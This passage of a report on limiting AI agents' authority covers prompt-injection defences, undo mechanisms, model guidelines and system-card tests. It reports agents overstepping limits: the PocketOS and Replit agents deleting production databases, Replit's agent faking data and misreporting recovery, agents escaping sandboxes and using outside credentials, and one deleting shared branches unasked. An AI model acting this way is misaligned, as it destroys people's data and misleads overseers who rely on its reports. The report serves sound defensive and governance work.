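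Some measured losses come from the benchmark itself. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an AgentDojo case in which the planted text replaces the bill the agent has to pay, so the agent could not have completed the task under any defence. Ma and colleagues' figures for lost tasks avoid this problem because they come from runs without attacks. Most of these tests used small or older models, and the losses could differ with the strongest models of late 2026.

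CaMeL also needs rules written for each application. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left it out of one comparison because its rules were specific to the original benchmark and could not be faithfully transferred. Writing the rules may take a few days for a company with one invoice process, but it could be the main obstacle for a general assistant.

Neither design protects against a harmful action that the task permits. Progent gives the example of an attacker who persuades a shopping agent to favour one product among several valid choices. A false invoice for a plausible amount, from a supplier the company uses, poses the same problem.

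### The Rule of Two

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is much simpler to apply. It lists three things an agent might be able to do: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. An agent working without supervision should be able to do no more than two of these in one session. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to validate its actions. Bhattarai and Vu call essentially the same combination the "Lethal Trifecta".

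A prompt injection attack needs a way to reach the agent, something worth taking or damaging, and a way to take or damage it. Removing any one of these breaks the attack. For example, an agent that reads the web and private files but cannot send or change anything may produce a misleading summary, but it cannot leak the files.

The invoice agent has all three properties, because it reads outsiders' emails, sees purchase records and makes payments. The company could divide the work between one agent that reads each email and fills in the supplier, order number and amount on a fixed form, and another that pays from the form without seeing the email. This stops a hidden paragraph from reaching the paying agent, but the outsider still supplies the amount and could give a false one, so software must compare the form with the purchase order.

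The rule is also aimed at attackers, and it does little to restrain an overeager agent. An agent that reads only trusted files complies with the rule even if it can delete all of those files.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

The Rule of Two applies to a whole session, while most permission systems check each action separately and so miss harmful combinations like those described earlier. Under such a system, an agent allowed to read a database and email outsiders may do both, in any order.

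Kaptein and colleagues propose that each decision should take into account the agent's path, meaning the steps it has already taken. Each rule in their system has four inputs: the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes, and a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done. The rule then outputs the probability of a violation. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

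One rule scores any message to an outsider by the most sensitive data the agent has read so far. The score is 0.8 if that data is at level 4 out of 5, and 0 if the agent has read nothing sensitive. Another rule blocks external actions by high-risk agents until the agent's history includes a human approval. The software can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity level reached and whether anyone has given approval, instead of rereading the whole history each time.

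This deals with several of the invoice agent's harmful combinations. A rule can block payment to an account whose details changed recently. It can also apply the payment limit to the total paid to one supplier, so that splitting a large payment no longer gets around the limit.

Combining many rules is harder. Kaptein and colleagues calculate the chance that an action breaks at least one rule as 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…, where each *p* is one rule's score. Three rules that each score 0.2 give a combined score of about 0.49, which might be enough to block an action that no single rule would have stopped. The formula treats the rules as independent, so it counts a fact twice when two rules respond to it. The researchers acknowledge that the scores in their software measure severity and are not yet tested probabilities. They suggest first running new rules in a mode that only records what they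 would have blocked.

Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiment, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing such a system. The paper also assumes that agents do not plan around the rules, which Kaptein and colleagues considered reasonable for the agents of March 2026 but called fragile. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July is a reason to rely less on that assumption, although OpenAI had reduced their safeguards on hacking. If an agent writes a script and runs it as a single step, a rule that checks only the step will also miss what the script does.

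### Requiring evidence before an irreversible act

A record of the agent's steps may still lack the most important fact. Bird's software could not identify whose booking it was cancelling, and an invoice agent's history does not show whether the goods arrived. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that an agent should be free to plan as it likes but unable to carry out certain high-risk actions itself. Those actions would require evidence from independent sources, whatever the agent's reasoning. The proposal is modelled on how institutions already treat powerful people. A doctor may reason privately about a patient, but prescribing a controlled drug requires a patient record, a check for interactions with other drugs and a valid licence.

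The agent first declares the action it wants to take, and a central hub replies with a random identifier and a list of the evidence required. The agent then collects a digitally signed statement from each source. Each statement includes an expiry time and the identifier, which prevents the agent from reusing the statement for another action. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, confirms that no evidence is missing and applies a fixed rule. It refuses the action by default. If the rule is satisfied, the hub either performs the action or issues a narrow permission for it, and records the decision in a log that reveals tampering.

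In Salfeld-Nebgen's software example, an agent can release new code only with signed results from the testing system, the code-review system and a security scanner. The results must show passing tests, at least two approvals and no serious vulnerabilities. The agent can submit these results but cannot forge them, because it does not hold the signing keys.

For an invoice, the evidence might be a purchase order from the purchasing system, a delivery record from the warehouse and the bank's confirmation that the account belongs to the supplier. The agent must not be able to change these sources, because a signed copy of the supplier's record proves very little if the agent can edit that record.

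A signature shows who made a statement but not whether it is true, so a careless warehouse clerk could still approve a delivery that never came. Facts can also change between the check and the action, and short expiry times reduce this risk but don't remove it. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that an agent could still pursue a harmful goal through steps that each have proper evidence. The proposal has a working prototype but no measured results. Collecting several statements for every action would be too slow for much routine work, so the proposal suits payments better than inbox searches.

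### Permissions for the invoice agent

The table applies these limits to the invented invoice agent. All amounts and periods are invented too.

| Action | What the agent may do | Limit enforced outside the model | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Read mail** | Read the invoice inbox only | A separate model with no tools reads each email and fills in a fixed form | The form contains a false amount |
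| **Read orders** | Read, never write | Only orders from the supplier named on the form | The form names the wrong supplier |
| **Draft a payment** | Create drafts | The amount cannot exceed what remains unpaid on the order | The agent matches an invoice to the wrong order |
| **Pay** | Request payment of a draft | At most 50,000 per supplier per week; proof of delivery; no change of bank details in the past 30 days | A false invoice matches a real, unpaid order |
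| **Change bank details** | Nothing, though it may pass on a request | The agent's account has no write access to supplier records | A fraudster deceives the employee who handles the request |
| **Email a supplier** | Send one of a few standard messages | Only to addresses already on record; at most 100 a day | A supplier gets the wrong standard message |
| **Delete a duplicate** | Nothing, though it may mark a record as suspect | The agent's account cannot delete records | A genuine invoice waits unpaid |

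The company has withdrawn two of the agent's seven actions entirely. Changing bank details is rare, so the agent saves little time by doing it, and a change could send every later payment to a thief. Deleting duplicates is more common, but marking them achieves most of the benefit.

The company uses the agent to make payments, so it limits them instead of forbidding them. At the hypothetical error rate used earlier, the agent could still make five wrong payments a month, because a wrong payment can satisfy every rule in the table. The weekly cap limits each one to 50,000, so the company could lose at most 250,000 a month to these errors, minus whatever it can recover.

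## Making actions possible to undo

An agent will make some mistakes even within well-chosen limits. How much an organisation can recover depends largely on what it set up beforehand. PocketOS, whose coding agent had too broad a credential, lost its live database in April 2026 and got it back three days later.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token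 to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted deletions. In nine seconds, a single call deleted the production database, which customers were using, and the backups stored in the same volume.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, though this one is consistent with a common kind of honest mistake.

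On Saturday, rental companies had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The "30+ hours" in Crane's post is how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data, not the length of the outage. His customers were already working from the old backup when he wrote the post. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

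Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that the call deleted the volume immediately. Crane is the only source for the credential mismatch, the unrelated file, the token's original purpose, the nine seconds and the age of the old backup, although news sites such as TechSpot repeated the nine seconds.

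Abdelwahab disagrees with Crane on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab lists narrower types but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also believed the recent backups were gone. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them look unavailable on screen, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster.

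Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their mind, but there was no delay when a program sent the same request directly to Railway's servers. A Railway employee had already explained in a public support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that such deletions were immediate and permanent, after a customer deleted the wrong production volume this way on 13 April. After the PocketOS incident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to both routes and delayed the deletion of backups too.

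### The Replit deletion

A similar incident had occurred nine months earlier, in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs the business site SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a programming platform. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. According to the AI Incident Database, it also produced fake data and wrongly claimed that the database could not be rolled back to an earlier state. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data. SaaStr attributes the false claim partly to the agent not having access to Replit's documentation on backups.

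In both cases an instruction failed to prevent the deletion, and the first information about recovery was wrong. An owner who had believed the agent or the screen might have given up on data that still existed. A recovery procedure is therefore worth testing before an emergency and writing down where staff can find it without asking the agent.

Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, improving rollback and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation probably matters most, because the agent can no longer access the production database. Customers can now restore a production database to any moment in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on their plan, according to Replit's *Data recovery*.

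### Techniques for undoing an action

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever is undoing the action must be able to write it back without outside help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. An ordinary activity log often fails the first condition because it records that a file changed but not what the file contained. PocketOS failed the second because only Railway could restore the volume. The conditions are hard to meet, and of the 203 tools in their collection that change anything, their draft ratings class 115 as irreversible.

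A dry run previews what a command would do without carrying it out. Amazon's cloud service and Kubernetes, a system for managing cloud software, offer dry runs for some commands. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggested that other services do the same, so that users could inspect an agent's proposed change before it took effect. A preview works only if a person or program recognises the problem in it. For PocketOS's agent, a preview might have shown only a volume's identifier, not that customers depended on the data. The system's state can also change between the preview and the action.

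A snapshot is a copy of the data at one moment. Databases can make snapshots with little storage by saving only what has changed since the last one. Neon, the company that hosts Replit's databases, can open an earlier state as a separate branch, so a user can look at it before deciding whether to restore it.

Restoring a snapshot also removes every later change, including other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by undoing an agent's edit to a file after someone else had edited the same file. Restoring the whole file erased the second person's work in all eight trials. A merge program, which compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit, preserved that work in the four trials where the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

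**Versioned files.** Version-control software such as Git keeps every saved version, which makes it more precise than a snapshot of a whole system. But it covers only files inside its own directory, and the effect of its undo commands depends on what has been saved since the agent's change. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent saved a change and a colleague then saved another. The usual command for undoing the latest change removed the colleague's and left the agent's in place. A safer procedure first checks that the latest change is still the agent's.

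When someone deletes a volume on Railway, software marks it for deletion, emails the administrators and waits 48 hours for a cancellation before destroying the data. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* (Abdelwahab), published before the PocketOS incident, describes this process with simplified code. In that code, an error during the waiting period unmarks the volume and keeps the data. But if the original request doesn't ask for a delay, or lacks certain details, the code deletes the volume at once. It would be safer to delay every deletion by default, unless an authorised person specifically asks otherwise.

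A delay on deleting volumes doesn't protect the data inside them from other commands. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer posting as docrocket-mad had run a command that emptied a database but left its volume in place. Replies on Railway's forum said that the PocketOS safeguards did not apply and that Railway could do nothing without backups. Delays can also confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, saw that a volume was still listed, assumed the deletion had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could make the same mistake and then look for a more forceful method, so the response to a delayed request should state clearly that the deletion is pending.

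**Held payments and messages.** Software can put an outgoing email or payment in a queue, sometimes called an outbox, and release it later. Cancelling it before release fully undoes the action, because nobody outside has received anything. However, a held payment may miss its due date, and an agent that needs an answer to a held email has to wait.

An undo log records each change and the information needed to reverse it. To undo the changes, a program works backwards through the log, because later changes may depend on earlier ones. The program can't reverse effects missing from the log, such as a payment that another system starts automatically when an invoice's status changes. It also has to save the old value before making a change. If the save fails, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats the change as irreversible.

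### Compensating for what cannot be restored

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. This usually requires locking the data until the transaction ends, which is impractical when a task lasts hours or involves several companies. For example, an airline will not freeze its bookings while a traveller chooses a hotel. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long transaction into short ones, each with a compensating transaction that makes up for its effects.

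Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, use the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car. Call the bookings *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃, and the cancellations of the first two *C*₂ for the hotel and *C*₁ for the flight. If the car booking fails, the full sequence is:

*T*₁ → *T*₂ → *T*₃ fails → *C*₂ → *C*₁

The hotel and flight bookings take effect as soon as the agent makes them, and if a later step fails, the saga cancels them in reverse order. In general, a saga of *n* steps should end either with all *n* steps succeeding, or with the first *j* succeeding and their compensations running from *C*ⱼ back to *C*₁.

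Compensation may not put the traveller back where they started. The airline may keep a cancellation fee, and somebody else may have missed the hotel room while the agent was holding it. A compensation can also fail, for example if the hotel's cancellation deadline has passed. It is worse when the agent cannot tell whether an action failed. If the car company's reply never arrives, the booking may still have gone through, and assuming that it failed could leave the traveller paying for an unwanted car. The agent should check the booking's status before compensating or trying again.

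Ordinary business software can list the compensations in advance because a programmer has fixed the order of the steps. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so its software has to record each step and work out the compensations from that record.

### Agents with built-in undo

GoEX, from 2024, was an early attempt to build undo into the software that runs an agent's actions. Patil and colleagues argued that people often find it easier to judge a result than proposed code, so the agent should act first and let the user keep or reverse the outcome. For files and databases, GoEX could either restore a saved version or have a language model write a command to reverse the change. Restoring a saved version is more reliable, but a reversing command is faster and needs less storage. Because the model could get the command wrong, GoEX could first test it on a small imitation of the data. For actions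 that can't be undone, such as sending email, GoEX restricted access instead.

The paper describes a design and includes no error rates. It also overstates what can be undone in one example, which treats deleting a Slack message as undoing the send, even if someone has read it.

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether being able to undo actions helps an agent finish its work. Their agent, also called STRATUS, repairs faults in cloud systems. In each attempt, it records the system's state and then runs at most 20 commands. It scores the severity of the fault before and after, using a weighted count of alerts, broken service commitments and lost computing capacity. It keeps the changes if severity has stayed the same or fallen, and otherwise undoes them in reverse order. In one example, severity rises from 12 to 18 during a repair but ends at 9, so STRATUS keeps the changes.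 In another, a faulty software version raises severity from 15 to 30, and STRATUS restores the earlier state.

STRATUS forbids any action that has no undo, and it replaces some dangerous actions with safer ones, for instance by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. The researchers compared three versions on 13 repair problems, using GPT-4o:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
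|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped very little unless the agent could return to a clean starting point, because each failed repair left the system harder to fix. The sample was only thirteen problems and the model is old, but the difference is large. Being able to undo actions can therefore make an agent more capable as well as safer.

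The guarantee that STRATUS never leaves a system worse than it found it holds only if the undo works perfectly and nobody else changes the system in the meantime. It also covers only the state after each attempt, so customers could still suffer while severity stood at 18. And the severity score would miss a harm that triggers no alert, such as the loss of old records nobody is using.

RAC, a system by Perera and colleagues, is designed for ordinary business tasks. It logs every tool call, and when one fails it retries, then looks for another tool, and finally compensates for the completed steps. On airline customer-service tasks, an agent with RAC succeeded in 97% of runs and a similar agent without it in 82%. A harder test asked for flights for three people and always made the third booking fail, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC managed this in two of three runs, a rival system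 called SagaLLM in one, and agents without special recovery software in none. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed all three runs. There were too few runs to rank the systems precisely, but none was reliable even with a simple three-step saga.

RAC also treats a tool as having no lasting effects if it can't find a compensating action for it. This is risky because RAC could report a successful rollback after an agent has sent an email or permanently deleted data. The STRATUS rule is safer because an action with no known undo never runs.

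*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays the effects of an agent's actions so that there is less to compensate for afterwards. It treats an entire task as one transaction. The agent edits a private copy of the files, while its messages and other external actions wait in an outbox. At the end, software checks the whole sequence against a set of rules and either releases everything or discards it. This can catch steps that look harmless individually but are harmful in combination. In the researchers' example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and drafts a message to colleagues. Cordon tracks that the message came from the log and can stop it even if the summary has reworded the secret.

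The researchers built 45 risky tasks. An unprotected agent completed the harmful action in all of them, adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Discarding changes to local files typically took Cordon about 4 milliseconds. The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score is good evidence that the checks work but much weaker evidence that Cordon would stop unforeseen harms. Cordon also can't recall a message after releasing it. If the software crashes while sending, it resends only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed, which is a sensible rule for payments.

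Such systems are still unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, found that rollback was the rarest of the capabilities it examined, and that undoing external effects was rarer still. Undoing actions is harder when several agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that reversing one agent's actions may require coordinating with others that have acted in the meantime.

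### What undo cannot reach

A backup can restore lost data, but it cannot undo a disclosure, such as an agent emailing a customer list to the wrong company. A leaked password is a partial exception, because the owner can change it, after which the old one no longer works.

Promises can also be hard to undo. If an agent confirms an order and the supplier buys materials to fill it, the company can cancel the order and perhaps compensate the supplier for the materials. But it can't return the supplier to its earlier position, particularly if the supplier turned down other work. For actions like these, the useful controls apply before the action takes effect, such as a hold or a person's approval.

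An action can be undone only if the undo window is longer than the time it takes to discover the mistake and start the recovery. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been ample. But the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and a company with nobody monitoring its systems over the weekend would not have discovered it until Monday, after the 48 hours had passed.

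When checks are slow, actions need to stay reversible for longer. Dayos reviews a sample of its agent's simplest tickets every two weeks. If errors occur evenly over that period, about half of those in the sample will be more than seven days old when the reviewer sees them. That is too old for Replit's shorter restore period but well within its 28-day one. Waiting also makes recovery harder, because more legitimate work gets built on the mistake.

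### Keeping backups out of the agent's reach

A backup protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent cannot destroy it. PocketOS had backups, but as far as its staff could see, deleting the volume deleted them too. Crane concluded that a backup should never be in the same volume as the data it protects. A separate volume under the same credential would not have been enough, because PocketOS's token covered the entire account and the agent could have deleted both volumes.

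The account that stores backups should therefore have its own credential, which the agent cannot read. If the agent must create backups, it can have permission to add new ones but not to change or delete old ones. The agent should also be unable to weaken any other part of the recovery process, for example by shortening the retention period, switching off a deletion delay, editing the undo log or deleting the email that warns administrators about a scheduled deletion. An agent could do any of these things without bad intentions. For example, an overeager agent asked to free up storage might reasonably identify old backups as the largest unused files.

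An agent's power to restore a system to an earlier state also needs limits. Replit warns that its rollback feature removes every change made after the chosen point. An agent allowed to roll back a shared system whenever it notices an error could erase a day of other people's work while trying to correct one record. It is safer to let the agent reverse its own recent changes, provided nobody has built on them, and leave larger restorations to a person.

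### Undo for the invoice agent

The hypothetical invoice company can now give each action an undo method and a time window, using invented periods. The agent cannaccess the archives or the settings that control the holds.

| Action | How to undo a mistake | Time window | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Read mail** | Read the archived email again and correct the form | 90 days | A payment already made from the wrong form |
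| **Read orders** | Nothing to undo | None needed | Confidential prices, if they have reached an outsider |
| **Draft a payment** | Delete the draft | Until the agent requests payment | Nothing |
| **Pay** | Cancel during the hold; afterwards, ask the bank or recipient for the money back | One working day to cancel; no guarantee afterwards | Money the recipient has spent or refuses to return |
| **Change bank details** (employees only) | Restore the previous details from the record's history | 30 days, while software blocks payments to that supplier | Any payment made after the block ends |
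| **Email a supplier** | Cancel during the hold; afterwards, send a correction | One hour to cancel | Whatever the supplier has read or acted on |
| **Delete a duplicate** (the agent only marks it) | Remove the mark; if an employee has deleted the record, restore it from the archive | Any time for a mark; 90 days for a deleted record | A late fee, if the invoice was genuine |

The hold on payments is the most valuable entry because it lets the company cancel a mistaken payment at no cost, instead of trying to recover money it might not get back. But it helps only if somebody finds the error within a working day. Suppliers may not report it in time, since an underpaid supplier may take a week or two to complain and an overpaid one may never mention it.

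The company therefore needs to check payments during the hold. With 1,000 invoices a month and 20 working days, about 50 payments will be waiting each day, few enough for an employee to look through. But at the hypothetical rate of one wrong payment in 200, that employee would find nothing wrong on more than three days out of four.

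## What can be asked of the model itself

An employee who checks the invoice company's held payments has less to catch if the agent rarely proposes a bad one, which depends partly on how the developer trained the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document describing how their models should behave, including when they act on someone's behalf.

### How a written principle becomes a tendency

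Developers train a model to follow these documents; it does not look them up before each action, as a permission gate does with its rules. During training, the model attempts many tasks, and people or other models score the attempts against the written principles. The developer then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional AI. OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help its models internalise its principles, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

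Training gives a model a tendency to behave in certain ways. Unlike a list of permissions, this tendency can carry over to situations nobody described, but it can also fail in situations the developer's guidelines cover. Training usually also rewards finishing the task, so a badly designed reward can teach a model to get round obstacles. *SpecEval* (2025) tested models against their developers' published guidelines and reports significant gaps between the guidelines and the models' behaviour. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully follow its latest guidelines.

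### What OpenAI asks of its models

The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec groups its principles under five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains.

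Side effects are changes an agent makes that were not the point of the task. The principle that a model should control and report them used to be a root-level principle, which users and developers cannot override. It is now a user-level principle, so a user can explicitly set it aside. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regrets the demotion but passes on an assessment from Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. Under a separate root-level rule, the model must "treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. An agent that followed this rule would be less likely to assume, as PocketOS's agent apparently did, that a deletion affects only a test copy.

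Under the Spec, a model should check with the user when an instruction is unclear, or when the user might regret it on reflection. For example, an angry email can't be unsent. The model may point out that the user could regret sending it, but the user decides. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes four more examples in which a model acts for someone. The last column of the table covers whether software outside the model could enforce the same behaviour.

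| Task | What the Spec asks | Could software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Book a business trip to London | Propose limits first, here $4,000 and 24 hours, and never exceed them, even to the user's benefit | Yes, with a spending cap and a credential that expires |
| Pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking | Stop if the bank details differ from last month's | Yes, by comparing account numbers |
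| Get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means | Don't invent a death in the family to qualify for an exception; admit failure and ask whether to pay | Hardly, because the lie would be an ordinary message to the airline |
| Apply the new security rules on a company's wiki | Pause at an order to switch off two-factor authentication and make outside accounts administrators | Partly: software can refuse those two changes, but not every harmful setting |

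In the wiki example, the order might come from an intruder. By default, instructions that a model finds in a web page or document carry no authority. The Spec also tells a model not to bypass a restriction by delegating, so an agent that is not allowed to delete a file must not have a subagent delete it.

### Where Anthropic's constitution differs

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives similar practical advice. It advises special caution before destructive actions, when a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. On long tasks, it suggests ways to lose less time waiting, such as sending a person a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that are easy to reverse. Claude should treat instructions in a document or a tool's output as information. If another agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude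 should treat the message as a report that someone approved, which it may need to confirm.

The two companies differ more in how they try to produce this behaviour. The Model Spec consists mainly of rules of action, while the constitution emphasises character and virtue, and thezvi thinks the October revision widened the contrast. Rules make it easier for an outsider to tell whether a model complied, for example by stopping at the changed bank details. An emphasis on character relies more on the model understanding why a limit exists. That understanding is useful when no example fits, but it is harder to check.

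OpenAI also wants the model to use judgement. It objects both to a model that follows instructions only literally and to one that privately decides what a person "really" wants. But thezvi complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they teach little about hard cases. The invoice example is open to this criticism, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud. The decision would be harder if the supplier had announced the change a month ago, an employee had confirmed it by telephone, and the payment was due today.

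### What the system cards measure

Developers publish a system card with a new model, reporting tests of its abilities and risks. For the models of autumn 2026, the clearest published figures on exceeding authority come from a test that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox. It had more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Anthropic counted how often each model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results:

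| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos 5** | 39% |
| **Claude Mythos 5.1** | 21% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 5.1% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 3.3% |
| **Claude Mythos 5.2** | 3.1% |

The test measures whether a model will leave a task unfinished when the only way to finish it is to exceed its authority. PocketOS's agent faced a similar choice when it hit a credential mismatch, and it went looking for another token. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 differ by about four scenarios in 1,800, which is too few to rank them.

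These rates do not translate directly to ordinary work. Most office tasks have a legitimate solution, so a model has less reason to exceed its authority than it had in the test. But Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than earlier Claude models did, and it might behave differently when it has no such suspicion.

A good score on this test is also weak evidence that an agent will avoid other kinds of misconduct, because an agent can stay within its sandbox and still carry out a harmful order there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests as an agent without the extra safeguards used in live products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

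Anthropic does not treat its test results as conclusive either. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The company kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2, and thezvi tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Zhao and Lin found a 0.9% rate of prohibited actions for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This rate cannot be compared with Anthropic's 3.1%, because Zhao and Lin used office tasks with different temptations and counted different failures.

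### "Clean up old branches"

Many engineers and security specialists would give such improvements little weight when deciding what an agent may access. The consultancy Thoughtworks argues in *Real-world lessons in agentic authority and overreach* that "a prompt is not a control." Its main evidence is the attack on Hugging Face, in which some of OpenAI's agents reportedly wrote that their actions were out of scope or harmful, and continued. The case shows that a model can recognise a limit and still cross it, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in normal use, because some safeguards were off and some of the tasks encouraged agents to look for another route.

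A model can also misread a limit or lose track of it. During a long task, the harness may replace the earlier part of the conversation with a summary to save space. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "don't touch the shared server", the model continues without it.

The opposing argument is that nobody can write a rule for everything. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. In the flight-change fee example, the agent has to be able to send the airline messages to negotiate, and a permission system cannot easily distinguish a true statement about a bereavement from a false one.

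An agent asked to "clean up old branches" tried to delete every branch on a shared server that matched a pattern. This case is a harder test for both positions.

A fixed rule against deleting anything on the server would have stopped the agent. It would also have blocked a user who wanted the server tidied, though they could still do it by hand. A worse weakness is that the rule allows every deletion on the user's own machine, where a branch that was never uploaded may be the only copy of a week's work. A second rule could protect branches that exist nowhere else, but no rule can settle what the user meant by "old". A branch that nobody has changed for six months might be abandoned, or it might hold the version that one customer still runs.

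A model with good judgement would list the candidates, separate the user's own copies from the shared ones and ask which to delete. Anthropic sets a useful standard in its instructions to the model that reviews its coding agent's actions. The user's request establishes what is authorised, and anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In the incident, the agent had chosen both the server and the pattern itself, and it didn't ask the user about them, though it could have.

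The server deletion should have an enforced limit, because the limit is easy to state and a mistake could destroy other people's work. The model can decide which local branches are old, provided a backup exists. Three of the four tasks in the Model Spec table divide similarly, with software enforcing the budget, the account number or the security settings and the model handling the rest. The airline messages have no good rule to enforce, so an owner who cannot accept the occasional lie would have to read each message before it goes out, or not use an agent for that job.

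### Small failure rates and large volumes

Even a very reliable tendency produces failures if an agent acts often enough. Suppose a model makes the wrong choice in 0.1% of risky decisions, which is an invented figure but a much lower rate than any in Anthropic's sandbox test. Over 100,000 such decisions, the expected number of failures is:

100,000 × 0.001 = 100

If a model's failure rate is *p* and its decisions are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another, the chance of at least one failure in *n* decisions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 decisions at a failure rate of 0.1%, that is about 63%. If each of the invented company's 1,000 monthly invoices involved one risky decision, the company should expect at least one failure in most months. For 100,000 decisions, the chance is practically 100%. To have a 90% chance of getting through 100,000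 decisions without a failure, the model would need a failure rate of about one in a million.

AI agents' errors are probably not independent. Every copy of a model has the same training, so an instruction that misleads one copy will probably mislead others that receive it. Suppose the 100,000 decisions came in 100 batches of 1,000 nearly identical cases, and the model got each batch either entirely right or entirely wrong. With a 0.1% chance of failure per batch, the expected total would still be 100 wrong decisions. But there would be about a 90% chance of no wrong decisions and about a 10% chance of at least 1,000. A company could therefore run an agent for months without a problem and take this as proof that the agent was safe.

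Attackers break the assumption in another way, because they look for the cases where the model fails and repeat them.

It also takes a lot of testing to establish that a failure rate is this low. A model that went through 1,800 independent trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.17%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the agent's real work.

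Better models may not reduce the total harm. In an April review, *Claude Mythos*, thezvi noted that the first Claude Mythos reportedly took overeager actions less often than any earlier model. But people will probably give a more capable model more important work and supervise it less. If the failure rate falls to a tenth while the number of risky decisions grows twentyfold, the number of failures doubles.

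## Choosing which actions a person must approve

A person who checks an action before it runs can catch some of the mistakes that permissions and training do not prevent. But reviewers cost money and may pay less attention as requests pile up, so an organisation has to decide which actions are worth their time.

### Four ways to involve a person

The strictest method holds every tool call until a person approves it. The reviewer can stop any step, but must judge each one without knowing what comes next and may have to answer hundreds of requests from a single agent.

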